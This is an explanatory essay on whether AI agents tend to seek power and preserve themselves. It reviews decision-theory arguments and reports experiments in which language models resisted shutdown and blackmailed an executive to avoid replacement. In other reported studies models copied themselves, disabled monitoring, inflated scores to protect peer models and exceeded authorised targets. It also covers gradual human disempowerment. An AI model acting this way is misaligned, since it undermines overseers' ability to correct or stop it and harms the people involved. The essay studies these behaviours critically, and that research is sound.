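Thorstad replies that the size of the error matters. An agent that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous agent would care far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Known training failures are far less serious. Researchers once rewarded a simulated agent for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

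These were very simple systems. Thorstad expects language models, which understand instructions and morality much better, to make fewer mistakes of this kind. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he called far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model knew what people would object to, but weak evidence about how a more capable agent would act, since an agent can know the right answer to a moral question and still act badly. Thorstad acknowledges that an agent planning to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

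### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine the pursuit claim. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. She might want to calculate the digits of pi or put the Nike logo on the Moon. He therefore drew her desires at random, under three assumptions. The value she gives a possible world has the same average for every world, it is as likely to be above that average as the same distance below it, and it is independent of the value she gives any other world. He then worked out which choices would be rational given such desires.

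If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to choose either. For any set of desires that favours one act, an equally likely set reverses all her likes and dislikes and favours the other. So if she has to choose between surviving and shutting down, and will have no later choices, we should expect her to shut down half the time. In the earlier example with ten outcomes, staying on was best nine times in ten because it let the agent choose later among nine outcomes, rather than because of any advantage in survival itself.

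Gallow did find that Sia has some biases in more complicated decisions, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act that might lead to any of several worlds is an average over the good and bad ones, so such an act is rarely the best available.

She also leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she gets whichever she prefers. She changes them only if she prefers getting *a* with changed desires to getting either *a* or *b* with her current ones. That happens one time in three, so she keeps her desires two times in three.

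Finally, she leans towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. She will turn down the first prize nine times in ten, because that is how often she prefers one of the others.

This last bias does not always favour survival, even though dead agents make no choices. Gallow's example is a version of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she lives, she faces the same choice again. In a game of at most ten rounds she has eleven possible plans: she can stop before any of the ten rounds, or play them all. Ten of those plans begin with playing, because playing leads to more choices. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably risk her life at once.

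Gallow concluded that we shouldn't give better than even odds to Sia promoting her own survival unless we know more about the decision she faces. He also warned against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

The assumption that an agent's desires are random is as questionable here as it is in the theorems. Gallow accepted it for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's case starts from ignorance about an agent's goals. In a discussion of his earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, he said this assumption was where he could see room to object.

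Clark's argument in *The Veto Variable* (2026) doesn't depend on how common goals that take time to achieve are among all possible goals. If an agent has such a goal, it achieves less of it by shutting down early. Clark concedes that this gives the agent an incentive to keep running but doesn't establish how strong that incentive is, so the argument doesn't predict what the agent will do.

### Which position is more powerful?

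Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, and tried to specify when it is true. He described an agent's position by the probabilities it can give to each final outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does, and more. He proved that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position improves the agent's chances whatever its goals, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to reach it.

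Survival roughly fits this description. A surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, and it has other options too.

Tarsney and Gallow's apparent disagreement about survival comes from different assumptions about what an agent can care about. Tarsney's agent ranks only final outcomes, so it loses nothing by surviving and then doing nothing. Gallow's agent, Sia, can also care about how she reaches an outcome. For example, she may want to calculate pi so much that she would rather not stop, even to remove a threat to herself. Tarsney's assumption seems closer to an agent that people build to produce results, but real agents may well care about what they do along the way. Tarsney himself notes that nobody could be certain an agent would seek power if it might be strongly averse to it.

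But most real choices, such as the one between a laboratory and a printing press, open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can work as either a guard or a sponsor. A guard can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A sponsor can raise the chance of any one to 25 per cent, leaving the others at about 8 per cent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest would rather be the guard, because it can then rule that outcome out. If it wants only one outcome, it would rather be the sponsor, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of getting it instead of the guard's 11 per cent. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't say which job it would take.

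This difficulty disappears if the agent could bring about almost any outcome it liked, but it still has to consider what it might lose by trying. Suppose total control would be worth 100 to an agent and a failed attempt would be worth nothing. If its present prospects are worth 50, it gains by trying whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, but if they are worth 90, it needs a chance above 90 per cent. Tarsney thinks we may learn fairly little from the argument about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like total control and may give up a quiet life by seeking more power.

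### Would an agent protect its goals?

Gallow considered the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their desires. An instrumentally rational agent takes suitable means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent that drops a goal and then does nothing to achieve it hasn't neglected any goal it still has.

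In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan and colleagues, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she leaves the wall half finished. According to Southan and colleagues, Marian is never irrational, because she worked towards a blue wall for as long as she wanted one.

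The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it never will be if she loses the goal. This seems right to me. If she had thrown away her paint on the first evening, we would call that irrational, and the wall would have ended up the same. Southan answers that the cases differ because without paint Marian would still have the goal on the second day and would fail to achieve it. But on the first day she wants a blue wall, and how she feels about it later makes no difference to whether the wall is blue.

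The outcome depends partly on what kind of goal an agent has. Another commenter compared two agents that make paperclips. Each can choose between two actions that both produce ten paperclips now, but one will also make the agent want cakes instead. If an agent cares only about the paperclips it is making now, it has no reason to avoid that action. An agent that cares about its lifetime total has a reason to avoid it, because it will stop making paperclips once it wants cakes.

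Southan accepted that developers might well build AI systems of the second kind, since people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. He regards this as a fact about what people are likely to build rather than about what rationality requires. That distinction matters for Bostrom's thesis, which is meant to cover even very alien minds, but much less for predicting what the agents that companies sell will do.

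### Why a weak tendency might still matter

Companies want agents that can finish long jobs, so they have good reason to train them by rewarding success over long periods. An agent that loses track of its goal or gives up at the first obstacle will finish fewer jobs, so this training tends to strengthen habits of keeping to a goal and getting around obstacles, which can include a shutdown. Training an agent to stop on request works against these habits, but nobody can be sure which habit an agent will follow in a new situation.

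Even a weak tendency to resist could be a problem. If people shut down a million agents a day and each has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of resisting, about a hundred will resist every day. This is mostly a nuisance when the agents are weak, but a very capable agent might need to succeed only once. Tarsney writes that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". These are good reasons to test agents and limit what they can do, but they don't establish whether the true chance is one in two or one in a billion. Thorstad is right that predicting catastrophe is a strong claim that needs its own evidence.

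Clark argues that even an agent with good goals could have a reason to weaken human control. For example, an AI system that runs a country's hospitals might want people to be healthy and be sure it knows how to achieve this. It would have no reason to kill anyone, but it might believe that the few officials who can switch it off could do so by mistake. To prevent this, it could make itself indispensable or persuade the officials never to use the switch. Even if this made the officials' lives worse, their welfare would count for very little in a goal that adds up the welfare of millions.

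As Clark acknowledges, this doesn't follow if the agent thinks it might be wrong. An agent that is unsure of its goals, or expects to make mistakes, has a reason to want officials who can correct it.

### Do language-model agents have stable goals?

All these arguments assume that an agent has a goal steady enough to plan around. Language models are not particularly agentic on their own, as Tarsney points out, but developers build agents out of them. The user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the steps and reports the results back to the model. The user can change the objective at any time by typing something new. An agent that books flights on Monday and cancels them on Tuesday doesn't seem to have any lasting goal about flights. During a single job, though, it may keep a goal long enough to make staying switched on useful until the job is done.

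Training may also leave a model with more lasting tendencies, such as trying to be helpful or to finish what it starts. Philosophers disagree about whether these count as goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite work by Cappelen and Josh Dever arguing that today's language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. Clark considers it an open question whether leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and says researchers still dispute how common settled goals are.

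We can apply the test used on the mouse and its cheese to AI agents. If an agent resists shutdown because shutdown would keep it from finishing a job, it should stop resisting when it learns that another agent will finish the job equally well. If small changes in the wording of its instructions start or stop the resistance, a stable goal probably doesn't explain it.

Unstable goals would make the argument from instrumental convergence less useful for prediction, but they wouldn't make agents safe. If, halfway through a job, an agent stopped following an instruction not to delete customers' files, it could do a lot of damage without trying to preserve itself.

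### Grids, markets, firms and states

The reasoning that gives the coffee robot a reason to stay on applies only to something that ranks outcomes, sees its own continuation as a means to the ones it prefers, and acts on that. The ranking also has to be reasonably consistent. Clark's argument, for example, excludes an agent whose preferences run in a circle, which can easily happen to a group that votes. (Competition can favour systems that last without any of this, but that is selection rather than reasoning.)

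That reason doesn't apply to a power grid, because only the people who run the grid rank outcomes. In February 2021, during a severe cold spell, the operator of the main Texas grid ordered utilities to cut off power to millions of homes, because the whole grid might otherwise have collapsed and taken weeks to restart. More than two hundred people died in the storm and the blackouts. The operator's staff ranked a partial blackout above a total one. They put the grid's survival ahead of some customers' immediate needs so that it could keep supplying electricity to customers in general.

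A market is a harder case. Clark counts a system as goal-directed if its behaviour closely resembles the pursuit of some objective. A market might qualify, because economists can sometimes describe a competitive market as if it were maximising the total gains from trade. But a market doesn't represent its own continuation or take steps to secure it, and its sellers often try to escape competition by fixing prices. A stock exchange that earns a fee on every trade has a clear interest in keeping its market open, but that interest belongs to the firm rather than to the market.

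Firms can meet all the conditions, as when a board fights a takeover. But a firm is also a means for its owners, who may do better without it. If a chain of bakeries is worth $80 million as a business but its buildings would sell for $100 million, the owners gain $20 million by closing it. In a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon, the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors' duty was to get the best price for the shareholders rather than to keep defending the company. Film producers often set up a company to make a single film and have little use for it afterwards. Managers and workers usually lose more than shareholders when a firm closes, so whether it fights to survive depends a good deal on who controls it.

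States probably fit the reasoning best. A government can plan for its country's survival, it has an army and a treasury to act with, and no shareholders can sell the country. But the usefulness of power doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues note that a state can seek power without trying to destroy every rival, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, even though an army is useful for many things a state might want.

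Some states have even chosen to end. In August 1990 East Germany's parliament voted to join West Germany, and the country ceased to exist in October. Most of its voters had backed parties that favoured unification, and many expected to live better in the larger state. They treated East Germany as a means to living well, and gave it up for one they preferred. In 1961 an earlier East German government, seeing that people would leave if they could, had chosen to preserve the state by building the Berlin Wall to stop them.

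## What have AI systems done when faced with shutdown or replacement?

Since late 2024, researchers have staged scenarios in which someone is about to shut down or replace a language model. Many models did not resist, but some interfered with the shutdown and others blackmailed the person who had arranged it. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect some of this behavior, but the behavior has several possible explanations.

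A model that resists shutdown might have persistence as a goal, meaning that it aims to keep running regardless of its task. It might only be trying to finish its current task, just as a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off. It might have received two conflicting instructions and misjudged which one mattered more to the user. Or it might be imitating stories, since its training text probably included a lot of fiction about computers that refuse to be switched off. Clearer instructions should fix a misunderstanding, but they might have little effect on a model that aims to stay on.

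### A maths quiz that ends in shutdown

The best-known experiment comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned that fetching the next problem would shut the model down. The team counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

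Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to solve the problems and had given them no reason to think the shutdown served any purpose. The team then added a request to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its work lowered its rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the team told it that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction".

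Those requests were in the user's message. Developers can also put instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user writes anything. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that moving the request there consistently made models more likely to resist, even though the system prompt is supposed to carry more authority. This may be why Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, gives a rate of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under strong wording, far above Thorstad's figure.

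According to Chin, models also resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again. This is consistent with persistence as a goal, but "you will never run again" also sounds like a line from a film, so the models may have been imitating fiction.

### Making the order of priorities clear

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built their own version of the quiz in 2025 and ran it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure, under which the model complied only if it immediately fetched the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Trying to hand in the answers early counted as a failure. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent. When they told it that allowing a shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should keep fetching problems, it complied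 every time.

They then told Gemini they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, and it still complied in all 1,000 runs. With the same instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, each complied in all 500 runs. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, a participant repeated part of this in Palisade's own environment. There, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original wording and in none with DeepMind's.

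Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. Gemini's written reasoning supports this conclusion. It included speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where the model did not comply in the original set-up, and in 89 per cent of the runs where it disobeyed an advance request to allow shutdown.

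Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a drive to survive, and agreed that the models were largely trying to complete the task. But they noted that a very similar instruction of their own had not eliminated resistance in every model, and that anyone who tries enough wordings can find one that removes a particular behaviour. Their caution is reasonable, because even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be about 3 in 1,000, which would mean many failures for a widely used agent.

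The two sides disagree more about whether "only finishing the task" is good news. Some readers of the DeepMind work argued that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this behavior, even in a model with no lasting wish to survive. DeepMind's side replied that an aim is much easier to manage when a written instruction can override it than when a model carries it from job to job. That seems right, but somebody has to foresee the conflict and write the instruction. The researchers could do this in the quiz because they knew exactly when the shutdown would come.

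### Interrupting ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested interruptions that were not part of the original task. They took recordings of AI agents working on software, cut each one off at a random point and inserted a request to stop. The recordings came from two standard tests of programming agents, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real developers' sessions. Some requests only said to stop, while others mentioned an emergency elsewhere in the company or a nearly exhausted budget. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

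Across 63,000 trials with seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials with no way to check the request. In a further set, they hid a fake request to stop in a file or a database result that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to ignore it. The results for Terminal-Bench were:

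| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

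Anthropic's Fable 5 looks rather disobedient in the middle column, but it was also very hard to fool with a fake request, and it stopped refusing once it could check who was asking. Gemini stopped for almost anybody. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore better described as doubt about who sent the message, and better wording alone would not remove that doubt.

Doubt about whether a shutdown request is genuine doesn't explain every failure to comply. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one benchmark run, Kimi confirmed a shutdown request and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. When there was no signature check,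 agents carried on working without formally refusing in 77 per cent of the failures.

On all three sets of recordings, agents complied most readily when the message said the team had cancelled the task. Cancelling a task removes the reason to continue for an agent that aims to finish it, but not for one that aims to keep running. The comparison isn't perfect, because the cancellation message didn't mention switching anything off.

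Biyani and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the method. They recorded how an agent responded to a request to stop but gave it no chance to prevent the request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would have received a perfect score.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The most widely reported experiment gave models a way to prevent their replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave sixteen models access to a fictional company's email. Each model had a business goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. It could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

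Lynch's team then varied the scenario. When there was no goal conflict and no planned replacement, most models never blackmailed anyone. In another version, the model still faced replacement but had no particular goal, and the team added a message that the new system had the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed someone. This behavior is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task, since the model had no assigned goal for its successor to neglect. In some runs the model reasoned that self-preservation was critical. In others it doubted the message about the successor, or assumed that the company was making a mistake because the model had served it well. Lynch's team suspected a mixture of causes.

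The main objection is that the scenario left the models few other choices. Chin notes that the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options. The inbox also contained one deadline and one scandalous secret, both about the same man, and a model trained on many thrillers could guess what usually follows. Defenders can answer that a scenario with an easy way out would not reveal whether a model was capable of blackmail. That is a good defence of the test as a measure of what a model might do under extreme pressure, but the 96 per cent figure is almost no guide to how often blackmail would happen in a real office. Lynch's team said it knew of no such case in actual use.

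Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. These statements may not reflect what the model believed, but they make it hard to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting by a model that thought nothing was at stake.

A less contrived set-up produced much lower rates. Chin describes an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research in December 2024. The model tried to copy itself and interfere with its successor in about 2 per cent of runs when it had a strongly worded goal and found messages saying that a new model would replace it. In a related test, it tried to disable monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs with a strongly worded goal and in less than 1 per cent without the strong wording.

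### The same upgrade from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to separate self-preservation from ordinary caution about upgrades. A company whose AI system scores 80 per cent on a set of tests might sensibly keep it over a replacement that scores 82, because switching costs money. The researchers told a model that it was the old system and asked for its recommendation, then told the same model that it was the replacement and asked again. If it said "keep" as the old system and "switch" as the new one, only the role could explain the difference.

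They ran 1,000 such scenarios on 23 models and recorded how often each model reversed itself in its own favour. Thirteen models did so more than 40 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 61 per cent, a fast version of Grok 4 78 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 3.5 per cent. A model answering at random would score 25 per cent, but it would also argue against its own role equally often, which the models almost never did.

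To find out which role was distorting the answers, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. As outsiders, the models tended to favor the replacement, and those with the highest scores departed from that judgment mainly when they played the old system. When the improvement was small, however, the models often chose to keep the old system as outsiders too. About half of the scenarios involved improvements of less than two percentage points, so some of the reversals probably occurred because models favored the replacement too much when playing it, rather than because they favored the old system too much when playing that role.

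A model can show a clear bias towards the old system without aiming to keep running. It may be arguing for whatever role it has been given, as a lawyer argues for whichever client they represent. The study's other variations don't settle which explanation is right. Calling the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered one Qwen model's bias from 77 to 68 per cent, while calling it a competitor raised the bias to 81 per cent. Both changes are consistent with a model that identifies with its successor, but also with one that is playing a role based on cues in the prompt.

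A low score isn't always a good sign either. In tests with real product names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any challenger, including some with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor 89 per cent of the time but by Claude only 27 per cent of the time, despite Claude's stronger results. A company that asked either model which AI system to buy would get poor advice.

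### Models that protected other models

Fortune (2026) reported on experiments by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues in which one model had to assess others and could learn from documents that a model with a poor result would be shut down. Some models inflated the scores or took steps to save the model they were assessing, and some did this only when they thought nobody was watching. Song said the instructions had not mentioned protecting anyone. An unfinished task or a wish to keep running does not easily explain why a model would protect a different one.

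The researchers suggested in a second Fortune article (2026) that the models might be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect their families and even strangers. They also suggested that the models might be generally reluctant to harm other agents. Either explanation would make this a different problem from self-preservation. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* arranges the findings in stages, from models that protect their own preferences, through blackmail, to models that protect one another. The stages are a convenient way to organise the studies, but they don't show that one tendency is growing, because a model that inflates another model's score out of something like kindness might still accept its own shutdown.

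### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations overlap, since a model that is unsure which instruction comes first may fall back on finishing its task. Still, they give different predictions when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change to the experiment | Persistence as a goal | Finishing the task | Ambiguous instructions | Imitation of stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is done or cancelled | Resistance continues | Resistance stops | Resistance mostly stops | Depends on how the scene reads |
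| Instructions say clearly that shutdown comes first | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops | Depends on how the scene reads |
| The same facts in plain, undramatic words | Little change | Little change | Little change | Resistance falls |

The first change is the best test of whether a model aims to keep running for its own sake. Rajamanoharan and Nanda made this change by sending the shutdown instruction after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time, even with the original, less explicit instructions. Together with the cancelled tasks in Biyani's study, this is fairly good evidence that most resistance during ordinary work occurs because shutdown would stop the model from finishing its task, and that ambiguous instructions make resistance worse.

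Some models resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal. They may have had persistence as a goal, or they may have been imitating stories they learned from. Researchers can test the second explanation by changing those stories. According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a Claude model on examples of AI safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AI cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

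Training can also make a model favor its own continued operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In one later conversation, the model was playing a university help-desk assistant, and the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident. The model kept recommending that the university leave it in place, citing everything it had learned about the users' problems. It didn't lie or refuse to do anything.

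These results show that examples in training can create or reduce self-preserving behaviour. They don't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because training on good examples could suppress a habit that came from somewhere else. According to Chin, Palisade's researchers suggest instead that rewarding models for correct answers in maths and programming teaches them to get around obstacles. Imitation may also turn into something more lasting. A model that has learned from stories to protect itself in many situations, however people word them, would have persistence as a goal in every sense that matters to its users.

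A more decisive experiment would let the model finish its task, give it an unmistakable shutdown order in undramatic language, and leave it an easy way to prevent the shutdown. None of these studies does all of this in a setting that a model would believe is real.

### What this says about current systems

The evidence that AI systems try to preserve themselves is weak, but it doesn't rule out the danger. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed nineteen studies and rated the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and is not a probability. None of the studies fully met their standard for resembling real use. They chose studies partly for their influence, which should favour striking results, but still found the evidence weak.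 The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so we can't infer much about newer ones from the rating.

Newer models do better on the old tests. Chin reports that recent Claude models have blackmail rates at or near zero in the original scenario, though Anthropic found other problems in high-pressure tests, including secret tampering with code. Anthropic also says that Claude Sonnet 5 takes fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 did, but that category is broader than resisting shutdown. A developer can train a model to pass a well-known test, so a good score on it is less informative than a good score on a test the model hasn't seen.

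The tests may be easy to recognise. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to judge whether each transcript came from an evaluation. On average, the judges gave a probability of 97 per cent for the Terminal-Bench transcripts, 79 per cent for the developers' sessions and 81 per cent for transcripts of real use. Because the developers' sessions scored close to real use, they are probably the best guide to ordinary behaviour. In those sessions, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 never failed to comply, while Qwen failed 6 per cent of the time.

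METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents in a real break-in seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them. OpenAI later built a test based on that incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how often the models exceeded their permission, not whether they avoided shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped when Biyani and colleagues asked it to, so a model that stops when asked can still do damage while it is running.

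Current leading models usually stop when an authorised person clearly tells them to. When they don't, they are most often carrying on with their work. There is little good evidence that any of them aims to keep running from one job to the next, although few experiments could have detected such an aim. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's refusal has no effect until the surrounding software carries out what the model has written. Developers can therefore put the off switch in that software, out of the model's reach, so that stopping the program doesn't depend on the model's agreement.

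## Would systems run by AI still need to benefit people?

An AI system that always stops when an authorised person tells it to could still help leave most people worse off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need singers. If AI takes over those roles, the institutions can carry on while people lose their influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment and think it could end in human extinction. Haff's rule of provision would not protect people whom the technosphere no longer needed.

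This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI agent seeking power. A manager who replaces a clerk with software, a minister who automates a tax office and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot each have an ordinary reason to do so.

### Workers, soldiers and audiences

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions would fail without them, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more. In one of their examples, a cup of coffee is available in a rich city because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and a customer can pay for it because someone else wants the customer's work. If AI does all these jobs more cheaply, the wages stop, and people without another source of income can no longer buy things.

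A company can copy an AI worker in minutes, while a person takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Young people who expect AI to take over an occupation will stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate. People might still live comfortably while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and food becomes harder to afford even as total output grows.

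Governments need people to carry out orders, and people can refuse. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Autonomous weapons would carry out such an order unless somebody had designed them not to. AI surveillance could help the police break up a protest before it grew. AI could also draft laws so complicated that people could not use them without AI help.

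The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always spread through people, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand American members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If software wrote, spread and responded to a doctrine, the doctrine could outlast its human believers. An early hint of this was "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and it still had a human audience.

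### Can one institution correct another?

If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this might keep people fed, but think it would make people more dependent on the state just as the state became less dependent on them. People who live on a government payment have no work to withhold in a strike, and officials can threaten to stop the payment. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read.

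Companies that profit from AI could use their money to influence politics and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that a loss of human influence in one area is likely to spread to the others. But they assume that the links between institutions neither inherently help nor harm people, so those links can spread good influence too. Voters who still had real power could restrain companies, so it matters which institutions weaken first.

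### A government that no longer needs its people

Suppose a government raises 100 in revenue, of which 70 depends on people's work and spending. It spends 20 on schools, clinics and other services for them, and would lose the 70 if it stopped. AI companies then take over most production, and the government taxes them instead.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that depends on people | 70 | 10 |
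| Other revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Left after spending 20 on people | 80 | 80 |
| Left if it spends nothing on people | 30 | 90 |

The services leave the government 50 better off before automation and 10 worse off afterwards, although it can afford them just as easily.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a different worry, that governments will lose revenue as AI systems replace workers, because workers pay income and payroll taxes and AI systems don't. The loss could be large, since those two taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, though some of the income tax falls on investments. Taxing AI companies would solve this, but it would also move the government towards the right-hand column of the table.

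The example exaggerates by treating the services as all or nothing. If spending 5 were enough to protect the remaining 10, the government would do best to spend 5, so the argument predicts deep cuts more than complete neglect. The example also assumes that officials care only about money. If they would give up more than 10 to help people, win an election or avoid riots, they would keep the full programme. After automation, the programme would depend entirely on such motives, which it didn't need before.

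### Oil and democracy

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that rulers who can live off oil or minerals have less reason to provide education, infrastructure or freedom. This is the "resource curse", and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call its AI version the "intelligence curse".

The political scientist Michael Ross tested part of this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil-producing countries were about 50 per cent more likely than others to have autocratic governments.

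It is hard to show that oil causes autocracy. A badly governed country may depend on oil because nobody dares to invest in anything else, or its earlier history may explain both its autocracy and its lack of other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil made countries more autocratic. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, but governments nationalised their oil industries and began collecting it themselves. That timing fits the argument, since oil can free a government from depending on taxes only if the government gets the money. There is also stronger evidence that oil helps existing autocracies last than that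 it destroys democracies.

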